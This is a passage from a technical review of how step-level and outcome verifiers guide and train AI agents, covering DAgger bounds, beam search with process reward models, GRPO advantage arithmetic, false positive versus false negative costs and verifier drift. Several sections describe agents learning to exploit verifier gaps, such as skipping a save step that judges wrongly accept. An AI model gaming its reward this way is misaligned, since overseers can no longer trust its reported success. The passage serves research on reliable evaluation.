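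Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a better bound for a learner whose error rate is *ε* in the states it reaches itself. If a single mistake adds at most *u* to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the learner's extra cost over *T* steps is at most *uTε*. The proof replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time. Each replacement changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most *u*.

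If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, *u* is small and the bound grows in proportion to *T*. If one mistake can ruin every later step, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the learner on the states it reaches itself. It starts with a policy trained on the expert's runs. Each round, it runs the latest policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state reached, and trains a new policy on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most *uTε*, plus a constant, where *ε* is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the states from all the rounds. This error may be higher than the error on the expert's runs, because the learner's mistakes lead to harder states.

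Part of this also applies to a verifier that steers an agent. Its held-out runs, like the expert's recordings, usually don't include the states that its own mistakes lead to. How much harm each wrong verdict does depends on how easily the agent can recover.

Other parts don't carry over. A critic that only interrupts does no harm when it misses an error, because the run continues as it would have without the critic. The *T*² bound is also a worst case, and a verifier that runs tests may be as accurate in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones. DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action in any state. The equivalent for a critic would be a label for whether interrupting improves the result, and estimating that usually takes several runs from the same state.

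*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a result that fits verifiers more closely. In the paper's system, the agent proposes several actions at each turn and a verifier picks one. An action's advantage is the change in the agent's expected result from taking that action instead of choosing for itself, assuming it works without the verifier afterwards. The verifier does no harm overall if the actions it picks have an average advantage of at least zero in the states the agent reaches when using the verifier. A test on recordings of the unaided agent measures the average over different states, so a good result there doesn't show that this condition holds.

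### Why better step scores may not bring more success

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed this problem for agents that operate phones and websites from screenshots. Developers often train and test such agents on recorded demonstrations. At each recorded step, the agent proposes an action, and a simple verifier accepts it if it matches the demonstrator's. A match is good evidence that the action was valid, but an action that doesn't match may also be valid, because there are often several ways to continue.

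Let *M* be the share of the agent's actions that match the demonstration, and *η* the share that are valid but different. The share of invalid actions is then 1 − *M* − *η*. Under some assumptions, Yang and colleagues prove that

live success ≥ 1 − *H* × *C* × (1 − *M* − *η*),

where *H* is the maximum number of steps and *C* measures how much more often the agent meets some states in live use than they occur in the recordings. The proof assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action. The chance of failure is therefore no higher than the expected number of invalid actions, and *C* converts the rate on recorded states into a limit on the rate in live use.

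Under the formula, the step score could improve in two ways without a gain in live success. The agent may drift into states that the recordings don't cover, which raises *C*. Or it may learn to imitate the demonstrator's habits while its other choices get worse. Suppose matches rise from 80% to 84% of actions while valid alternatives fall from 18% to 12%. The step score improves by four points, but invalid actions double from 2% to 4%.

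The bound is too loose to be a useful forecast. *C* compares the states at one particular step with the recorded states from all steps together, and each state includes the history so far. If every run has 15 steps, *C* is therefore at least 15, even for an agent that behaves exactly like the demonstrator. The bound again multiplies an error rate by at least the square of the run's length, so an invalid-action rate of 1% gives no guarantee over 15 steps.

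Yang and colleagues trained models with and without a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. Training reward rose about equally in both cases, but without the penalty, performance fell both on held-out recorded steps and in live phone tasks. So in this case the problem was visible in the held-out step score but not in the training reward.

Across saved versions of the models, the correlation between step accuracy and live success was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. The rank correlations were 0.83 and 0.53. The difference fits the theory but could be due to chance, because the reported p-values imply only about 14 versions in each group.

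Step accuracy also may not reflect a large improvement in live success. One change to a small model's supervised training gave more weight to the words that specify the action and added examples without written reasoning. Live success rose from 5.2% to 13.0%, while step accuracy on recorded Android tasks fell from 45.7% to 44.5%, or about five of the 398 test steps. A more forgiving score, which counted a step as right if any of four sampled actions matched the recorded one, rose from 59.8% to 64.6%. Sampling four actions may give more credit to an agent that knows several valid ways to continue.

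### Search that discards partial solutions

Step-level verifiers can also guide a search. In beam search, a model writes several possible next steps, the verifier scores each partial solution, and the system keeps the best few and extends only those. This saves computation, but the system can't return to a path it has discarded. If each selection has a 95% chance of keeping at least one path that could still succeed, the chance that one remains after ten selections is only about 60%.

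Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, which writes complete solutions independently. They measured coverage, so a problem counted as solved if any of the final solutions was right. One verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and another judged whether each step was correct. This table gives beam search's lead over repeated sampling in percentage points, for one 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark:

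| Difficulty | Chance-of-success verifier, 1 solution | 32 solutions | Step-correctness verifier, 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Beam search did better than repeated sampling when each method produced one solution, but worse when each produced 32. Repeated sampling overtook it at 4 solutions in one experiment and by 16 in another, even though beam search used more compute because it generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept.

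In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the chance-of-success verifier, the verifier discarded every partial solution that could still succeed during at least one selection step. Yu and colleagues counted a partial solution as viable if any of 4 or 16 attempts to finish it reached the right answer, so a few lucky finishes may be included. Some of the lost coverage may also occur because paths that survive a search often share their early steps, which makes 32 of them less varied than 32 independent solutions.

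But the verifier was clearly a problem. In the selections Yu and colleagues examined, choosing partial solutions almost at random kept a viable path more often than taking the top-scoring ones, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on difficulty levels absent from training. They also tried finishing each partial solution once and having the same verifier score the result. This helped most, by up to 6.0 points, when the new score completely replaced the score for the partial solution, so the verifier seems to be better at judging finished solutions than partial ones. They tested both changes on individual selections, not in complete searches.

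*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different model and verifier on 23 sets of maths problems. Choosing among eight finished solutions by their final scores was right 72.7% of the time. The best search method was right 71.9% of the time, not a statistically significant difference, and used considerably more computation. The verifier's score correlated with the correctness of the answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Search relies on scores for unfinished solutions, so a test on finished ones would overstate the verifier's accuracy during search.

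If a system keeps only one path, a single bad candidate with an inflated score can displace every good one, but if it keeps eight, that takes eight such candidates. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) proves that keeping more paths reduces the problem without removing it, because search still favours candidates whose scores are too high.

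A search can also undo earlier steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a verifier's score for each step reflects only the steps before it. Such a score is useless for choosing the next step, but it can show that the previous step was bad. The paper's algorithm therefore sometimes deletes its latest step, with a probability that depends on the verifier's scores and the model. If the score for finished outputs is exact, the algorithm's long-run distribution over those outputs is also exact, even when the scores for partial outputs are wrong.

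For a broad class of verifier errors, they prove that longer outputs don't make the final result less accurate. Their goal is to sample outputs in the right proportions rather than to find one correct answer. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) takes a simpler approach, keeping a limited number of partial solutions at each depth so the search can go back to them.

### Choosing one action at a time

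Agents can benefit from step-by-step selection even without going back. In the experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, the verifier was a stronger language model that read the run so far and picked one of four or eight proposed commands. The system ran only that command, and the agent then made new proposals based on the real result. These are the outcomes on Terminal-Bench, averaged over two verifiers:

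| Agent | Proposals per turn | Success | Wrong submission | Ran out of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 20.2% | 4.2% |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 1.1% |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 20.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 44.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 38.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34.6% | 5.9% |

K2-Horizon gained mostly by finishing more runs, since its share of wrong submissions hardly changed. The verifier shortened runs from about 70 turns to 41 with four proposals, partly by favouring commands that edited or tested something over those that only read files. Among failed runs in a sample of hard tasks, the share that repeated a failed command fell from 33% to 10%. Qwen3.6, the weaker agent, made fewer wrong submissions.

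If K2-Horizon's gain of 4.6 points is spread evenly over 41 turns, each selection improved the chance of success by about a tenth of a point. More likely, most selections made no difference and a few mattered a lot. A held-out test that weights every step equally could easily miss poor accuracy on those few.

These results are better than those from the maths searches, perhaps because the terminal's output shows when a choice was bad and the agent can respond. The verifiers were also more capable than the agents, and Bhandari and colleagues didn't test a weaker one. Their method used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the plain agent, and they didn't compare it with choosing among complete runs using the same number of tokens.

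### Mistakes that a loop can and cannot undo

The chance of recovery can matter more than the error rate. Suppose that at each step, a verifier's mistake has a 1% chance of putting a good run off course, and that a run already off course has a fixed chance of recovering:

| Chance of recovery per step | Runs off course after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

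Halving the verifier's error rate with no chance of recovery would still leave 39% of runs off course.

In coding, the agent can often restore an old version of a file, and a later test may expose an error that the critic missed. If a reliable test checks the final result and the agent has enough budget left to fix the problem, a wrong verdict along the way wastes time but need not lead to a wrong submission. Early false alarms can use up that budget. In the study by Vasudev and colleagues, the observed disruptions came from interruptions in the first two steps.

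Undoing a step is harder for an agent than for a maths solver. A solver can return to its exact earlier state by deleting a line of reasoning, but an agent may need a saved copy of the whole environment to undo a command, which Bhandari and colleagues note is often impractical. If a system removes an action from the agent's history without reversing the action's effects, the agent continues from a history that doesn't match its environment.

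Errors in memory can last even when every action is reversible. Suppose an agent saves 20 notes, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and a verifier catches 80% of the wrong ones. The chance that at least one wrong note remains is 33%. Later steps may treat that note as fact, and a verifier that compares new work with the notes will approve work that repeats the error. If each note links to its source, a later check can still find the mistake. Parashar and colleagues run their check when the agent saves a note, before other work depends on it.

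Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, so the verifier needs a different threshold for each kind of action. Suppose wrongly blocking an action wastes two steps. If a bad action takes four steps to repair, the system should block when the chance that the action is bad is above 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. If a bad action does irreversible damage equivalent to 98 steps, the system should block above 2/(2 + 98), or 2%. Thresholds this low work only if the verifier is well calibrated for small risks, which a high AUROC doesn't guarantee.

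## Which properties of a verifier matter when its verdicts are used to train the agent?

Best-of-N uses only the verifier's highest score, but training uses every score. Each score makes the agent more or less likely to repeat what it did in that attempt. A verifier can therefore be good at picking the best attempt and still train the agent badly if it scores the other attempts wrongly.

### From scores to updates

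Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, the verifier scores each one, and the training procedure compares each score with the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors in training, gives the formula for an attempt's advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

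The procedure makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely, and a larger advantage gives a stronger push. Suppose the coding agent writes four patches for one bug, of which the first two are correct. Here are the advantages under five sets of scores:

| Scores | Patch 1 (correct) | Patch 2 (correct) | Patch 3 (wrong) | Patch 4 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
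| No errors: 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| False positive: 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| False negative: 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Uneven: 0.99, 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 | +1.72 | −0.44 | −0.56 | −0.72 |
| Compressed: 0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The false positive makes the policy more likely to write patches like the third one and weakens the push towards the two correct patches. The false negative pushes the policy away from a correct patch.

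The uneven scores rank both correct patches above both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1 and best-of-four would submit a correct patch. But the first score raises the average so much that the second correct patch falls below it, and training discourages that patch nearly as much as the wrong ones. The compressed scores are poor estimates of the probability that a patch is correct, but they give exactly the right update because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant shift or rescaling of a group's scores.

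If all four patches get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. A single verifier error therefore matters a lot when the agent nearly always fails. If all four patches are wrong, one false positive gives a wrong patch an advantage of +1.73, where a perfect verifier would have given it zero. If only one patch is correct, a false negative on it removes the only useful signal. If all four are correct, a false negative discourages one good patch but encourages the other three, which is probably less harmful.

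### Two verifiers with the same best-of-N gain

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case in which best-of-N results did not predict training results. Its verifiers are language models that read a coding agent's whole run and final patch, then answer yes or no to whether the patch resolves the issue. The score is the probability of a yes, relative to a no. Two early versions, A and B, improved the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points when they picked among finished attempts. The agent trained with A's scores as rewards improved steadily, while training with B's scores became unstable and eventually collapsed.

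A's AUROC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. Shum and colleagues argue that both differences matter in training. Every pair in which a failed run outscores a successful one lowers the AUROC and, in training, pushes the policy in the wrong direction. They say poor calibration makes the pushes too strong or too weak.

The argument about AUROC is reasonable, but the reported AUROC pools 16,000 runs across 500 issues, so some of the 0.095 gap between verifiers A and B may come from how well each recognises hard issues. GRPO compares only runs of the same issue, so the scores for eight randomly chosen issues, with 32 runs each, are more relevant. On those issues, A gave high scores to successful runs and low scores to failed ones, while B's scores for the two groups overlapped. B was therefore probably worse at comparing runs of the same issue, even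 though its top choices were about as good as A's.

The argument about calibration is weaker. The paper derives that a calibrated verifier produces, on average, the same update as the true labels, but this can't be right in general. Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time and a verifier scores every attempt 0.3. The verifier is perfectly calibrated on that task, but the agent learns nothing from equal scores. Good calibration isn't necessary either, since the compressed scores in the table above give the right update. Miscalibration is harmful when it distorts the spacing between scores in the same group, as the uneven scores do.

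A and B are also only one pair of verifiers, and the researchers describe them as early, small-scale versions. Both learned from 20,000 runs. A's runs came from several models and data sets, with two successes for every failure. B's came from a single data set, with four failures for every success, and included none by the models it would score. B was worse on both AUROC and calibration, so the comparison can't show which weakness, if either, caused the collapse. One pair is still enough to show that equal best-of-N gains don't guarantee equal training results.

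Other results in the paper also show that best-of-N is a poor measure of calibration. The researchers trained verifiers on different mixes of successful and failed runs, then had each choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a strong coding model. The verifier trained on two successes per failure had a calibration error of 0.121, and the patches it chose resolved 71.0% of issues. The verifier trained on four failures per success had an error of 0.299, and the patches it chose resolved 71.8%.

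Verifiers with similar AUROC can also differ widely in best-of-N performance. On runs by the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the final SWE-RM verifier had an AUROC of 0.783 and an older verifier had 0.776. Choosing among 32 attempts with SWE-RM raised success from 51.6% to 62.0%, while choosing with the older verifier gave only 51.2%. One likely reason is that the older verifier accepts at most 32,000 tokens. With the same limit, a verifier in the SWE-RM experiments could score only 12.5% of the runs.

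### Tests, a trained verifier, or both

Shum and colleagues trained the final SWE-RM verifier on about 100,000 runs. They then used its scores as rewards to train a 30-billion-parameter coding agent, with 16 attempts per issue, and compared these scores with rewards from unit tests. They also tried a hybrid reward that adds the verifier's score to a base value of 1 if the patch passes the tests, 0 if it fails and −0.5 if the agent doesn't finish.

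On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with the hybrid reward resolved 54.8% of issues in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained with tests alone. The verifier alone produced faster progress at first but a weaker final result than the hybrid. The researchers also tested the trained agents on four other benchmarks, with these success rates in percent:

| Reward source | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
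|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The hybrid reward was best on all four, and the verifier alone did about as well as the tests. The last row shows a verifier other than A and B. Shum and colleagues say it performs similarly to SWE-RM at best-of-N but has lower AUROC and worse calibration. It was trained on only 5,000 runs, all from one data set, so its calibration may not be the main reason for the poor results.

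The hybrid reward probably helps because it separates runs with the same test result. If all 16 patches fail the tests, a test-only reward gives no update, but the verifier's scores still differ. A passing patch never gets a lower reward than a failing one, because the verifier's score can add at most 1. However, the verifier can still change the direction of an update. Suppose three patches pass and get total rewards of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.1, while a fourth fails and gets 0.1. The third patch's reward is below the average of 1.25, so training discourages it even though it passed.

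When every run fails, the update depends entirely on how the verifier scores failed runs. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small score differences, so four failed patches with scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 produce the same advantages as one correct patch and three wrong ones.

### Training results that followed accuracy

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found a closer match between held-out accuracy and training results. They collected 931 runs by agents operating Android phones, and two to four people labelled each run. They then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter agent on the easier tasks in AndroidWorld, one of the benchmarks in their collection. The four training runs differed only in the source of the reward. One used AndroidWorld's rule-based state check, and three used the same judging method with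 different language models.

The table gives each reward source's errors on 205 labelled AndroidWorld runs, of which 78 succeeded and 127 failed. The error counts are calculated from the published precision and recall. The last three columns give the trained agent's success rate in percent.

| Reward source | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, final checkpoint |
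|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 1 | 10 | 54.6 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 11 | 5 | 45.4 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 4 | 19 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 18 | 5 | 39.9 | 26.4 | 25.9 |

More accurate reward sources produced better agents, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The rule-based checker also measured the final success rates, so the agent trained with it was evaluated by the same checker that had rewarded it. Wang and colleagues treat that result as an upper bound. Without it, the most accurate of three judges still produced the best agent, but that would happen one time in three by chance. The three random seeds apply to the evaluation, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

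The differences in accuracy are also small. GPT-5-mini made 16 errors on the 205 runs, and the other two judges made 23 each. All three judges used the same instructions and screenshots, so the study doesn't test whether accuracy would predict training results across judges with very different designs.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 rejected many successful runs, while Qwen accepted many failed ones. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did 2.7 points better on the easy tasks. This is weak evidence that false positives are worse, and Wang and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive. The 2.7-point gap is between each agent's best checkpoint, chosen using the same success rates that are being compared. On the full set of 116 tasks, the gap was 1.5 points at the best checkpoints and zero at the final one. Each full-set figure comes from 348 attempts, so chance could easily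 produce a gap of 1.5 points.

When a team uses a judge to rank agents instead, F1 matters more than precision. The researchers tested 30 judges, each a combination of judging method and language model. Each judge estimated the success rates of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, and the researchers compared the resulting order with the order from human labels. Judges with a higher F1 produced rankings closer to the human one (rank correlation 0.90). Accuracy was nearly as good a guide (0.89), but precision was uncorrelated with ranking quality (0.00). A judge can reach high precision by rejecting most doubtful runs, but it will then underestimate the success rates of agents that produce more of these runs than others.

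### False positives and false negatives

Simple algebra shows when each type of error does more damage in training. As before, let *t* and *f* be the verifier's true and false positive rates, and suppose its errors are otherwise random. Correct attempts then score *t* − *f* higher on average than wrong ones. If the training procedure doesn't divide scores by their standard deviation, the average update is the ideal update multiplied by *t* − *f*, the Youden index. As long as *t* is greater than *f*, random errors slow training without changing its direction, and the two types of error do equal damage.

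Dividing by the standard deviation makes the cost depend on the task. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the verifier accepts a share *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* of attempts. In a large group, the average advantage of correct attempts exceeds that of wrong ones by

(*t* − *f*) / √(*s*(1 − *s*)).

On a task the agent solves 10% of the time, this gap is 3.33 for a perfect verifier. It falls to 3.14 if the verifier rejects 10% of correct attempts, and to 2.29 if it accepts 10% of wrong ones. On a task the agent solves 90% of the time, the same false rejections reduce the gap to 2.29 and the same false acceptances reduce it to 3.14. False positives therefore shrink the gap more than false negatives do on tasks the agent usually fails, and less on tasks it usually solves.

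*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) tests random errors directly. The researchers retrained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters several times, adding errors to the verifier at fixed rates. These are the average scores on six benchmarks, each a mean over three seeds:

| Added errors | GRPO | VEPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 50.6 |
| 5% false negatives | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| 10% false negatives | 47.8 | 49.9 |
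| 5% false positives | 47.6 | 49.6 |
| 10% false positives | 46.8 | 48.8 |

VEPO is the paper's training method, which rewards variety among valid answers. With both methods, a 5% rate of false positives lowered scores more than a 10% rate of false negatives. This fits the formula if the model failed most of the training problems. Even a 10% rate of false positives lowered scores by less than two points, so a verifier with random errors can still be useful for training.

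The formula also helps interpret the phone experiment. With the error rates in the table, GPT-5.2 gives a wider gap than Qwen on tasks the agent solves less than about 35% of the time, and Qwen gives a wider gap on the rest. The two trained agents solved around 40% of the easy tasks, close to the point where the formula predicts no difference. GPT-5-mini gives a wider gap than either at success rates of 20% or more, which fits its better result. It did better than GPT-5.2 despite making more false positives, so a low false positive rate isn't enough to make a good reward.

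Real verifiers, however, don't make mistakes at random. Wang and colleagues looked for runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With Qwen, 71 of the 78 such runs were failures that the judges accepted. In one, the task was to find the nearest car park, and the judges accepted a search result without checking that it was the nearest. In another, the agent typed a note but never saved it. If a verifier always accepts unsaved notes, *f* is 100% for that behaviour, and training will teach the agent that it needn't save. *Checking the Checkers* notes more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, and agents can learn to exploit such gaps.

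Consistent false negatives may do less harm. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 shared errors were successes that the judges rejected, often because they relied too much on the last screenshot. In one case, the agent created the right folder and then moved to another screen. Training against that error might teach the agent to finish on a screen that shows the folder, which would do little harm. But if a verifier always rejects one valid method, the agent may stop using that method, and on some tasks the agent may have no other.

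### Accurate verifiers that teach slowly

A verifier can also rank every attempt correctly and still train an agent slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that score a language model's answers to general requests. They measure accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. They argue that training speed depends instead on reward variance, which is how much the scores vary among the answers the language model is likely to give to the same request.

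If the training procedure subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the compressed scores of 0.51, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 give advantages of ±0.005, while scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give ±0.5. The ranking is just as good with the compressed scores, but the resulting gradient is a hundred times smaller.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time in this bound becomes ten times as long. In a simplified model of the policy, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model can work because it scores one good answer far above all the others, even though it ranks the rest wrongly. In best-of-N, by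 contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the order of the scores matters.

The experiments trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used a high-quality reward model's scores as the true reward, in place of human preferences. One reward model ranked outputs perfectly but compressed their scores, with a variance of 0.11. Five others ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly, but their variances were between 0.31 and 0.63. The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, one imperfect model worked better than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. But with enough training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

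After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general, because the experiment deliberately included a model with perfect accuracy and low variance.

High variance alone isn't enough either. In a second experiment, several policies were trained with four public reward models. One model had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the highest true reward. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy.

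### How far normalisation solves the problem

GRPO removes much of this problem by dividing by the standard deviation. As the first table shows, the compressed scores then give the same update as perfect verdicts. Razin and colleagues had already put their reward models on a common overall scale, but GRPO rescales the scores for each task separately. Their main experiments used RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others and doesn't rescale. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, also omits the division, so compressed scores would slow training there too.

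Normalisation can't help when the scores are identical, and it magnifies noise as much as signal. Suppose a verifier scores correct patches 0.01 higher on average than incorrect ones, but random variation moves each score by about 0.05. Normalisation makes the updates larger without making them correct more often. A within-task test would reveal this, because the verifier would rank only about 56% of pairs correctly.

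A group also has to contain attempts that the verifier can tell apart. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one excellent kind of answer and nearly identical, lower scores to everything else. If the policy produces that kind of answer 1% of the time, it will appear in only 8% of groups of eight, and the other 92% will provide almost no useful training signal. The same reward model would be much more useful for training a policy that produces such answers often.

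Identical scores are common when tasks are hard and the verifier only accepts or rejects. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on long command-line tasks, each with a set of automatic checks. Most attempts scored zero when the reward required passing every check, so they instead rewarded the number of checks passed, divided by 20. With this reward, the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

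An earlier training run with an all-or-nothing reward improved the agent only from 43.8% to 47.2%. That run also used different tasks and a weaker starting model, and the researchers acknowledge that no experiment isolates the reward's effect. Rewarding partial credit also differs from rewarding success. An attempt that passes 19 of 20 checks earns 0.95 even though it fails the task, while a complete solution to a task with four checks earns 0.20.

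Even with the graded reward, GRPO did worse than PPO, an older method, in their tests. The agent scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 training steps with GRPO, but reached 56.2% after 10 with PPO. PPO trains a second model to predict a run's score and rewards the agent for beating that prediction, rather than comparing attempts at the same task. Yang, Shi and colleagues attribute GRPO's result partly to groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. But 20 steps is a short test, and GRPO needed repeated attempts at each task, so its budget covered fewer tasks.

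In experiments with a smaller agent, a higher learning rate made the prediction model accurate sooner, but the agent's reward stayed flat. A model that predicts the verifier's score more accurately still can't detect progress that the verifier never rewards.

### A less accurate verifier can allow more training

Accuracy also has to be weighed against speed, because a slow verifier limits the number of updates to the agent. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to propose improvements to machine-learning programs. The reliable way to judge a proposal is to implement it, train the resulting model and measure its performance. The researchers built a faster critic that reads a description of the proposal and predicts whether it will improve the program, make no difference or make it worse. On held-out proposals, its two versions were right 60.7% and 63.3%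 of the time.

The critic judged each proposal 16 times. If at most three of its answers disagreed with the majority, the majority verdict became the reward. Otherwise, the system ran the real experiment. The researchers compared this with running every experiment, and gave both methods a budget of 10,000 experiments:

| Policy | Every proposal tested | Critic, with uncertain cases tested |
|---|---|---|
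| Qwen-3.5-9B | 19.57 | 25.21 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 19.29 | 24.55 |

These are average scores on a set of machine-learning tasks after training. The method with the critic needed real experiments for only 36.3% of proposals, so it could make about 110 updates, compared with 40 for the method without it.

The rewards in this experiment were more accurate than the critic's overall accuracy suggests. On held-out proposals, Bai and colleagues found that sending about 30% of cases to a real experiment caught around 70% of the critic's errors. If the critic is right 63% of the time overall, it would be right about 84% of the time on the cases it decides itself. Choosing which cases to send requires some sign of when the critic is likely to be wrong, which another critic with the same overall accuracy might not give.

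The comparison holds the number of real experiments equal, but not the number of updates or the total computing, since running the critic 16 times per proposal also takes computing. It therefore doesn't show that an update based on the critic's verdicts improves the agent as much as one based on real results. For a team whose main expense is real experiments, the extra updates more than made up for the critic's mistakes.

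## How does a verifier's accuracy change as the agent adapts to it?

A held-out test measures a verifier's accuracy on work by the agents that existed when someone built the test. The verifier can become less accurate afterwards even if nobody changes it. The agent may improve, leaving mistakes that are harder to spot. A system that keeps the highest-scoring work will also keep work the verifier overrates, and training the agent on the verifier's scores then makes it produce more of that work. A new test set of runs by a newer agent would include the harder mistakes, but it would capture the effects of selection and training only if the same verifier had been used to select that agent's work or train it.

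### Better agents make subtler mistakes

Suppose a set of unit tests misses 1% of crude errors and 40% of subtle ones. If 98% of an agent's wrong programs contain crude errors and the other 2% contain subtle ones, the tests accept 1.8% of its wrong programs. A better agent makes fewer crude errors, so perhaps half of its wrong programs are subtly wrong. The same tests then accept 20.5% of the better agent's wrong programs.

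Iyengar found this pattern in real tests. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the false positive rate of the original tests rose with the models' success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, another set of short programming problems.

A stronger model's accepted programs are still more reliable on average, as Stroebl and colleagues found, because fewer of its programs are wrong in the first place. For example, a weak model might succeed 10% of the time with a false positive rate of 1.5%, and a strong one 90% of the time with a rate of 31%, the lowest and highest rates that Iyengar reports. If the tests accept every correct program, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

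On tasks the strong model still often fails, though, passing the tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. If the model solves a task 10% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, nearly three-quarters of the accepted programs are wrong.

Subtler errors may not fully explain why a stronger model has a higher false positive rate. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the wrong acceptances in their data. A strong model's few remaining failures may be concentrated on such tasks, which would raise the rate even if its errors on any given task were no subtler. For reward models, Iyengar could remove the effect by resetting the threshold for each agent. Unit tests have no threshold to reset, so the tests themselves have to be improved.

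False negatives can increase too. Many maths verifiers use hand-written rules to compare the final answer with a reference answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three of these verifiers. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were right, but they often rejected right answers written in an unexpected form. On the hardest of four data sets, they accepted only 78% of correct answers. They also did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve more problems whose answers are complicated and can be written in many ways.

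### Selection favours overrated work

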